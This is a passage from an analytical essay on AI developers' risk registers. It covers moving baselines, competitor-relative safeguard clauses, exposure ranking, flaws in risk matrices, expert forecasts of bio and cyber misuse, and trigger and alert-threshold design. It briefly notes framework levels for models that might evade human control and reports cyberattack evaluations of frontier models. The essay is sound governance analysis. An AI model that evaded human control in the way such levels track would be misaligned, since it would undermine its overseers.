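Suppose the developer in the example entry allows each new model to raise the residual risk by up to 10% over the previous one. The present risk is 0.7% a year and the tolerance is 1%. If every release used the full allowance, the next four would bring the risk to 0.77%, 0.85%, 0.93% and 1.02%. The fourth would exceed the tolerance even though every release had passed its comparison with the previous model. At this rate the risk would roughly double every seven releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this sort of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline.

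The verdict also depends on what would happen without the model. Suppose criminal groups would have a 0.4% chance a year of carrying out such an attack by other means. Assume for simplicity that they would use the model instead if it were available. The present model adds 0.3 percentage points to that risk. By the fourth release, competitors' products might have raised the risk without the developer's model to 0.9%. The table compares the possible verdicts, including the one reached when the baseline is a rival model with no safeguards and a 2.0% risk.

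| Baseline | Present model (0.7%) | Fourth later release (1.02%) | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Starting point | 10% higher than the third | Within the allowance |
| Same model without safeguards | 65% lower | 65% lower | Safeguards work as well as before |
| World without the model, fixed at 0.4% | 0.3 points higher | 0.62 points higher | Added risk has doubled |
| World without the model, updated to 0.9% | 0.3 points higher | 0.12 points higher | Added risk has fallen |
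| Rival model without safeguards, at 2.0% | 1.3 points lower | 0.98 points lower | Safer than the alternative |

The updated baseline is the most misleading. Measured against it, the developer's added risk falls by more than half, even though the chance of a disastrous attack rises from 0.7% to 1.02%. Both numbers are correct, but someone who saw only the added risk would think the situation had improved.

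The developer also has to say whether its tolerance limits the total risk or the added risk. If the 1% limit applied to the total, the fourth release would exceed it. Suppose the developer later decided that the limit applied only to the risk its model added to the fixed 0.4%. The total could then reach 1.4%, and the limit would hold until the eighth release, but the register would still list the tolerance as 1%.

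Comparing each release with both the first recorded level and the previous one would expose the drift early. The second new release, at 0.85%, would exceed a 10% allowance measured from the original 0.7%. The entry should name its baseline and date, and keep the original estimate when staff add a new one. Experts can correct the original if they later find it was wrong and explain why, but they should not change it because a new product has reached the market.

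### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code of Practice requires a full assessment of systemic risk before a company places a model on the market. The company does not have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which avoids some wasted effort.

The Code also uses the term "similarly safe or safer model" to compare one model with another. This can save a developer some work, because some of the evidence about a well-studied model also applies to a similar model that is no more dangerous. For example, if a smaller, cheaper version of the model in the example entry found fewer software flaws and ran behind the same filters, its developer could reasonably rely on much of the larger model's assessment.

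The choice of reference model determines whether it is safe to approve a new model because it is similar to an earlier one. Suppose the owner treats any model within 10% of the reference as similar. If the reference remains the original model at 0.7%, a model at 0.84% does not qualify. If each approved model becomes the next reference, the model at 0.84% qualifies by comparison with one at 0.77%, and the risk can rise by up to another 10% with each approval. "No more dangerous" must also cover more than test scores, because two models with identical scores can pose different risks if one has weaker filters or many more users.

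### When a competitor releases without safeguards

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the existing framework in September, when it assessed a new model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

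The clause applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

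Under its own text, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, but need only assess how the change would affect risk. The Frontier Model Forum's summary makes the clause sound stricter by requiring OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk.

The requirement to be more protective than the rival also sets a low minimum standard. If the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would satisfy it. If the rival later added some, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own only enough to remain more protective. Outside this clause, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not attach the three conditions to that step.

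*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors, and rates the company lower on risk tolerance as a result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also compared their models with existing tools as of June 2025. However, the clauses it quotes from these companies concern how to assess a model's danger and do not expressly permit weaker safeguards.

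Anthropic has changed its approach more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. A later version of the policy let it reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than that competitor and to push for regulation.

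Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its existing protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It does not commit to following the more demanding industry recommendations on its own, but it has made commitments aimed at meeting them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Previously, competitors' carelessness was a reason for Anthropic to do less than its default.

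Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If the careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The example entry partly supports this argument. If a rival offered an equally capable hacking model without filters, many criminals turned away by the developer's filters would use the rival's model instead. Strict filters would then prevent fewer attacks but still inconvenience legitimate security researchers.

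However, some criminals might not switch, and a company that hosts its own model could add filters a month later. The argument is stronger for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Even so, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* opposes deciding whether to release an open-weight model by comparing it with the previous one, because each release would make the next easier to justify.

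Taking competitors' expected systems into account also creates dangerous incentives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would slow such a race, but companies could still weaken their safeguards one after another until they were only slightly more protective than the least careful company. OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

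The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts the exchange, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responds by listing sacrifices the company has made, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. These are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they do not replace a commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

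The best argument for allowing some adjustment is that companies would eventually break a promise that none of them could keep under competition, perhaps without announcing it. If so, the adjustment needs to leave a visible record. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge a change publicly helps, but readers could not tell from an acknowledgement alone how much danger remained. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk from its models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), interprets their main aim as candour about the full risk, including cases in which a model poses a substantial absolute risk but adds little to what others already pose. A register can do the same by recording the total risk next to the added risk, so that the total stays visible after a competitor's release.

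## Ranking the recorded risks

A full register may hold hundreds of entries, and no executive can study them all or pay for every safeguard the risk owners would like. In the organisations that Quinn and colleagues describe, senior managers use the ranked risk profile to allocate resources, delegate responsibility and choose which risks to address. They need this ranking even when every risk is within its tolerance, because some risks are much larger than others.

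### Exposure

The usual measure for ranking is exposure, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance a year that a fault will reveal customers' private conversations, at a cost of $5 million, which gives an exposure of $1 million a year. It also estimates a 0.5% chance a year that attackers will use its model to shut down a power grid, causing $2 billion of damage, which gives an exposure of $10 million a year. The attack therefore ranks well above the leak, even though it is 40 times less likely.

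Risks can be ranked on a single scale only if every impact is in the same unit, and AI risks involve deaths as well as money. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 1 million deaths on the same level as more than $100 billion of losses. If these thresholds were used to convert deaths into dollars, the first would imply about $20 million a death and the second $100,000. Neither is meant as a price, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. But because the same epidemic would look 200 times larger at the first rate than at the second, it is safer for a developer to rank deaths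 and money separately.

Exposure also doesn't measure what it would cost to reduce a risk. Suppose $1 million of extra monitoring would cut the power-grid exposure from $10 million to $9 million, while a $100,000 repair would cut the exposure from leaked conversations from $1 million to $200,000. The repair would reduce exposure by $8 for each dollar spent, compared with $1 for the monitoring, so the developer should make the repair first, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

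### Four ways to express a risk

Under Measure 3.4 of the EU Code, companies may express their estimate of each systemic risk as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in words or numbers. NIST's guide illustrates a fourth format, the loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that losses will exceed each of a range of amounts. The table applies all four to the cyberattack in the example entry, which had a residual risk of 0.7% a year. The other figures are invented.

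| Format | What the entry would show |
|---|---|
| Score | "High" |
| Matrix | "Probability: unlikely; impact: very high", or 0.1–1% a year and $1–10 billion |
| Probability distribution | 99.3% chance of no such attack, 0.6% of $500 million in damage, 0.09% of $5 billion, 0.01% of $50 billion |
| Loss exceedance curve | 0.7% chance of at least $500 million, 0.1% of at least $5 billion, 0.01% of at least $50 billion |

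The exposure is $12.5 million a year. The worst outcome has only a one in 10,000 chance of happening but contributes $5 million of that, more than either of the other two. An analyst who multiplied 0.7% by $500 million, the smallest loss that counts, would get $3.5 million and rank the risk much too low.

If the $50 billion outcome became five times likelier, the exposure would rise to $32.5 million. The score and the matrix would probably stay the same, but the curve would show the change. The curve also suits people who care more about avoiding a disaster than about average losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount.

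### Errors in risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour. Matrices are popular in fields from road building to counterterrorism, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

Suppose a matrix has two bands for likelihood, divided at 1% a year, and two for loss, divided at $100 million. A risk with a 1.1% annual chance of a $110 million loss goes in the top cell, with an exposure of $1.21 million a year. A risk with a 0.9% annual chance of a $900 million loss goes in a lower cell because its likelihood is just under 1%. Yet its exposure is $8.1 million a year, nearly seven times as large. A manager who started with the top cell would wrongly deal with the smaller exposure first.

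The top cell would also contain a 50% chance of losing $10 billion, which has over 4,000 times the exposure of the $1.21 million risk. Narrower bands make such errors smaller, but some risks will still fall just on either side of each line.

Cox showed that the bands themselves cause these errors, so careful scoring cannot remove them. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth. It performs worst when more likely risks are less severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. An AI developer's register probably has this pattern, because minor misuse is common and catastrophes are rare.

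Cox also worked out the conditions a matrix must meet for its ratings to agree at least roughly with exposure, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for project managers. At a minimum, every risk with the top rating should have a larger exposure than every risk with the bottom rating. But the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero, so it includes catastrophes so unlikely that they have almost no exposure. A matrix that meets the condition therefore cannot give its top rating to any risk in that band, however severe. Many of the AI risks that worry people most would fall there. If a developer gives them the top rating anyway, as seems prudent, its ratings no longer track exposure.

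Defenders of matrices value them mainly for the discussion they prompt. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that matrices keep a workshop focused on the most important risks. Talbot agrees with most of what the critics found, but objects that they study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them. This is a fair point, since anyone who knew that the second risk could cost $900 million would probably question its rank. However, staff who have that figure and a likelihood can multiply them to rank the two risks without a matrix. A matrix is most useful for a first sorting, before anyone has made careful estimates.

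### Uncertain catastrophes

Saeri and colleagues tried to rank AI risks with a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and each expert rated severity only in areas they knew. The experts assigned probabilities to severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for the next five years. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
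|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, and the intervals all overlap. The order also depends on what the experts were asked. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, ties for first on severity but falls well behind environmental harm (12%) if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The study supports treating the top few risks as a group, but their exact order means little. A developer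 also could not copy the figures into its register, because they cover AI as a whole and the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The uncertainty is greater still for a single rare event. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, that range would imply 5 to 1,000 expected deaths in the year. The outbreak could therefore rank far below or far above a risk with 100 expected deaths, depending on whom the developer asked.

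A risk's likelihood can also change quickly as models improve. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Such a change could leave an earlier ranking badly out of date.

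### Risks that share a cause

The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if all 18 catastrophes always happened together. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined probability from their results, since the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts to estimate it.

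Ranking risks separately can hide a large risk that is spread across several medium ones with a shared cause. Suppose a developer relies on one filter to control three risks, each with an exposure of $4 million a year that comes almost entirely from the chance that the filter fails. Each would rank below a separate risk of $8.1 million, even though together they come to $12 million and all three could cause harm in the same year. An entry for the filter's failure would rank near the top of the list, provided that the developer did not then count the same losses twice.

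A developer can add up exposures whether or not the risks are connected, but the chance of a disastrous year depends heavily on the connections. Statisticians can model them with copulas, functions that describe how several uncertain quantities move together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests copulas for cases such as several AI agents failing at once, but notes that choosing the right one can be hard. A developer with little data on joint failures would have to guess which to use. The dependencies that staff record for each entry are easier to use and would already show many of the connections.

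### Risks with no incident history

Analysts have no past AI-assisted epidemics to count, so they must estimate the probability of each step that would lead to one. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. The attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the six probabilities. Even if a model helped a great deal with planning, that chance could stay small if the laboratory work remained hard.

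Some stages can be completed in more than one way, which raises the risk. An attacker might synthesise a pathogen, take it from a collection or isolate it from the environment. If each route independently had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 27%. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the chance of success at this stage by almost two-thirds.

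Anterola and colleagues do not quantify the biological risk because the evidence is too thin. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed AI tests for stabilising a pathogen or spreading it, the stages with potentially the worst consequences. A risk without a number has no obvious place in a ranking by exposure, and staff who sort a spreadsheet by that column may leave it at the bottom. Until there is better evidence, the developer could rank it by the worst harm that experts consider credible.

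### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is the most detailed public attempt to estimate such risks. It calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If AI raised each of these factors by a fifth, the total would roughly double.

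The risk model has six steps. The first three produce the baseline without AI for nine attack scenarios. The researchers then chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI model can do. Next, they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they combined the answers in a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplied the values, which produced a spread of possible totals.

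Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached provided estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that this four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert could have to make 50 sets of estimates, and the process could take months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts.

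The AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for simple phishing. The human experts disagreed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. A few very large values pulled their average total for the ransomware scenario above the middle half of the distribution. Their estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

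The report advises against basing decisions on its exact figures but suggests that they can help to prioritise risks. Even that seems premature, because a ranking of the nine scenarios would rest mostly on the language model's estimates, which differed sharply from people's in the one case where the researchers could compare them. The model's estimates also implied that AI would reduce the damage from espionage, partly because their ranges were narrower than those of the original estimates without AI. Models have also improved since the study, which represented current ability with a model that solved 55% of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% by July 2026.

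Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They estimate that giving the public access would add $67.9 billion a year to global cyber harm, before counting any help that AI gives defenders. The estimate starts from about $500 billion of existing harm a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). Varying that figure alone across the interval moves the result from about $14 billion to $136 billion. About 73% of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, but this split is an assumption, because the researchers chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion. The estimate is much better support for their main conclusion, that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year, than for ranking one kind of attack above another.

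### Selecting risks by severity

Most developers avoid these difficulties by selecting a few severe risks for their safety frameworks and not ranking them further. This saves months of expert time and lets staff start on safeguards without first agreeing whether an epidemic has a 0.005% or a 1% chance. It also prevents a common nuisance from outranking a disaster because its average harm is higher. The method makes most sense for irreversible harms, which a developer cannot make up for in later years.

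However, a developer cannot use severity alone to decide how to divide its money among the risks it has chosen. If a company has one team to strengthen safeguards against either biological weapons or cyberattacks, rating both risks "severe" doesn't help it decide. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adds that developers who never measure risk cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it, or whether those safeguards are sufficient.

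Selecting risks by severity can also exclude harms that are small individually but large in total. A phishing attack that costs a company $50,000 is far from catastrophic, but a million of them would cost $50 billion. If the split in Anterola and colleagues' estimate is even roughly right, most of the added harm from a capable hacking model would come from attacks that are each too small to pass a severity test.

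A ranking also depends on which risks the company chose to record in the first place. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten at first, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyberattacks, and the company classified its model as "High" and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's more capable model triggered nothing under its policy, which by then had no cyber threshold. Anthropic delayed Mythos anyway, but not under a published rule.

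### The case for and against numbers

Critics of numerical estimates can point out that experts sometimes forecast badly. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure.

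Experts would be no more accurate if they used words instead of numbers, though. An expert who calls a risk "moderate" has also judged its likelihood and impact, but colleagues cannot tell whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage. With numbers, they can find and work on the point of disagreement. Nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical assessment over decades, with far more operating experience than AI developers have.

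A developer can combine severity and numerical estimates by keeping potentially catastrophic risks in a separate group, so that averaging doesn't lower their rank, and ranking the risks within each group by exposure. Risks whose ranges overlap heavily should count as tied until there is better evidence. The developer can then choose between them based on which it could reduce with the fewest resources. The EU Code also requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. This margin must account for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

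The laboratory trial also shows an advantage of writing the numbers down. Parry and colleagues went back to their 77 forecasters three months later, and 65 replied. After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. If the forecasters had written only "low", few would have had reason to change it.

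## Triggers that signal a need to act

The forecasters in the laboratory trial reconsidered their estimates because the researchers surveyed them again. A developer cannot survey dozens of experts every time a model improves, so it needs indicators it can measure quickly and often, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. It can then set triggers in advance, which are indicator values that oblige the risk owner to review the risk or act on it. A date or an event, such as a serious incident, can also be a trigger, but indicator values are harder to set because someone has to work out the right number.

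### Triggers and other limits

Safety frameworks and the EU Code contain several kinds of limit that are easy to confuse with triggers. The examples below all concern the cyberattack in the example entry.

| Term | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | How much risk is acceptable | A 1% chance a year of an attack that does at least $500 million of damage |
| Capability threshold | An ability that calls for stronger safeguards | The model can find unknown flaws in widely used business software |
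| Systemic risk tier | A measurable band used to decide whether a risk is acceptable | The model completes between 50% and 70% of a set of hacking tasks |
| Trigger | An observation that obliges someone to review or act | The model completes 42 of 100 hacking tasks |

A developer should expect to cross triggers but should never exceed its tolerance. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, defines a trigger as a set level that starts an evaluation, decision, adjustment or remedial action. Crossing one alerts people to a change while they can still act on it, and is not necessarily a sign of failure.

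Measure 4.1 of the EU Code sets out systemic risk tiers. The European Commission requires companies to define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for cyber offence or the other three risks that every signatory must assess. The company also has to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. The start of the next tier can therefore serve as a trigger, although a developer that only began building safeguards then would usually be too late.

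The Code also uses the phrase "trigger points", but more narrowly, for the moments when a company runs quick, often automated tests. The company may define these moments by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. Most of the triggers in a register would instead depend on the result of a test.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

A developer cannot tell from a capability score alone whether a risk is within its tolerance. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend pairing each trigger on the key risk indicator with a value that the key control indicator must reach once the trigger is met. The risk tolerance links the trigger and the control value, so a developer that sets any two of the three can work out the third.

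In the example entry, dividing the tolerance of 1% a year by the inherent risk gives the largest share of misuse attempts that can be allowed to get past the safeguards. Suppose experts have estimated the inherent risk for several possible scores on a set of 100 hacking tasks, and the current model scores 30%. All the figures are invented.

| If the model's score reaches | Estimated inherent risk a year | Share of attempts that may get past |
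|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 35% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10% |

At present 35% of attempts get past the safeguards. The critical level of the risk indicator is a model score of 50%, beyond which the developer needs better safeguards to stay within its tolerance. The control indicator also needs a trigger, because residual risk can rise without any change to the model. If criminals found a new way to disguise their requests and the share getting past rose from 35% to 60%, the residual risk would reach 1.2%.

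The hypothetical Cybench rule from Campos and colleagues has the same structure. At a score of 60%, it requires "security level 3", a grade for how hard the model is to steal. Protection against theft would not stop a criminal who paid for an account, so a real entry would need a second control indicator for misuse by customers. Campos and colleagues suggest such an indicator elsewhere, the number of interactions each month that get around the model's safeguards.

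They also propose indicators of conditions outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals or better tools for running the models. Such changes could raise the inherent risk while the model's score stayed at 30%. The experts' estimates in the second column of the table and every limit in the third would then be out of date.

The pairs are only as reliable as those estimates. Choosing the tasks with the harm in mind can make the link less arbitrary. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large US company by 10 percentage points. A test built from such tasks would be closer to the scenario in the register entry than a general hacking benchmark is.

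### Leaving time to respond

A trigger set at the critical level leaves no time to build safeguards. The developer needs an alert level below it, and how far below depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build.

Suppose the indicator is the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The critical level is 40 hours, the length doubles every four months, and new safeguards take six months to build. In six months the length will double one and a half times, which multiplies it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The alert level is therefore 40 ÷ 2.8, or about 14 hours. In general:

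alert level = critical level ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

The time needed also includes any delay before the developer notices. If it tests every two months, a model could pass 14 hours the day after a test, and the developer would have only four months left when it found out. Allowing eight months instead of six lowers the alert level to 10 hours. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

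| Assumptions | Alert level |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, 6 months to build safeguards | 14 hours |
| The same, with tests every 2 months | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 3 months, 6 months to build safeguards | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months, 12 months to build safeguards | 5 hours |

If progress sped up to a doubling every three months, an unchanged 14-hour alert would give four and a half months' warning, which is too little. The entry should record the assumed rate of progress along with the alert level, so that someone can check whether the assumption still holds. Companies that sign the EU Code already have to produce a similar forecast. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

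An early alert may lead the developer to spend months on safeguards for an ability that arrives late or never. The developer could reduce that risk by setting two alert levels. At 5 hours, the owner might only plan the work and estimate how long it would take, and at 10 hours the work would begin.

### Allowing for measurement error

A test score is an estimate, and a model can score below its true ability by chance. Suppose the critical score is 50% on a test of 100 tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. A developer that set its trigger at 50% would miss nearly half of the models whose true ability was at the critical level. To reduce the chance of a miss to about 5%, it would have to set the trigger about 1.65 standard errors lower, at 42%.

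The same calculation works for the control indicator, where higher values are worse. If at most 50% of misuse attempts may get past the safeguards, and the developer tests 100 attempts, it should act when 42 or more succeed. If the true rate were 50%, fewer than 42 would succeed only about one time in 20.

The lower alert level also causes more false alarms. A model with a true ability of 40% would reach 42% on more than a third of tests. A larger test helps with both problems. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, the alert level can rise to 46%, and the model with a true ability of 40% would trigger an alert less than 1% of the time. False alarms also add up across a register. If a developer watched five unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off in about 23% of rounds. Staff who had investigated several false alarms might be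 slow to take the next alert seriously, so a few well-measured indicators are better than many poorly measured ones.

These margins cover only chance variation among independent tasks. If half of the 100 tasks involve the same kind of software flaw, the true error is larger than 5 points. The allowance for error is in addition to the allowance for time. If a developer's measurement of task length could be too low by a factor of 1.5, its 14-hour alert should drop to about 9 hours.

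The EU Code requires companies setting a safety margin to consider improvements in capability after an assessment, tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. The Code does not prescribe a formula or minimum margin, so two companies could follow it and set very different alert levels.

### Alert levels in aviation

Airlines and airports can set triggers from their own records. In one method ICAO describes, they take an indicator's average over the preceding period and add one or more standard deviations, a measure of how much the figures usually vary. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so adding one, two and three standard deviations gives alert levels of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 for the next year. In many organisations, a higher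 level requires a more urgent response from more senior people.

A second example in the manual combines triggers with targets. An organisation with 100 runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) per million movements in 2018 wants to halve the rate by 2022 and sets a lower target for each year. It meets the target for 2019, but in 2020 it misses the target and exceeds the trigger in two reporting periods in a row. Managers therefore learn two years before the deadline that the plan is failing.

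The method appeals to AI developers because nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But it detects unusual change, and a dangerous change in AI capability may not be unusual. Suppose four successive models score 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on a test. The average is 35% and the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the first two alert levels for the next model are 46% and 57%. If that model scores 60% and the developer recalculates from the latest four scores, the alert levels rise by 10 points, to 56% and 67%, only because the models improved. Moving baselines hide growth in risk in much the same way. The alert levels never depend on the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

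ICAO also warns that triggers suit purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines, and are arguably less relevant where people are part of the system. Its rules do not require a trigger for every indicator. Misuse of AI involves people, and a new model has no past data. The method fits some control indicators better. A company that answers millions of requests a day could track the weekly rate at which harmful ones get past its filters, and a jump of two standard deviations would be good evidence that someone had found a new way past them. The company should also set a fixed ceiling, because ICAO's method gives an erratic filter a higher, more lenient trigger than a steady one.

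### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When it introduced these levels, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This is the same reasoning as in the 14-hour example. The company may test more often or change the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. This version, 3.1, was published on April 17, 2026, and was still the most recent on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July.

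A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The framework gives no score for the alert threshold below this level, and the company may use expert opinion and other information as well as tests. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much warning the threshold provides.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyses the risk and prepares a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the company concludes that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, as thresholds with a large margin for error often are. However, a company in a hurry could also respond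 to an alert by raising the threshold. A register would limit this danger by recording the old threshold, the score that crossed it and the reason for the change.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which serve a different purpose from alert thresholds. A model at a tracked level could already cause significant but not severe harm, and the company applies proportionate safeguards. There are tracked levels for weapons risks and for models that might evade human control, but so far none for cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. For example, the company itself decides where the alert thresholds are, whether a model has crossed them and whether to move them.

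### xAI's numerical limits

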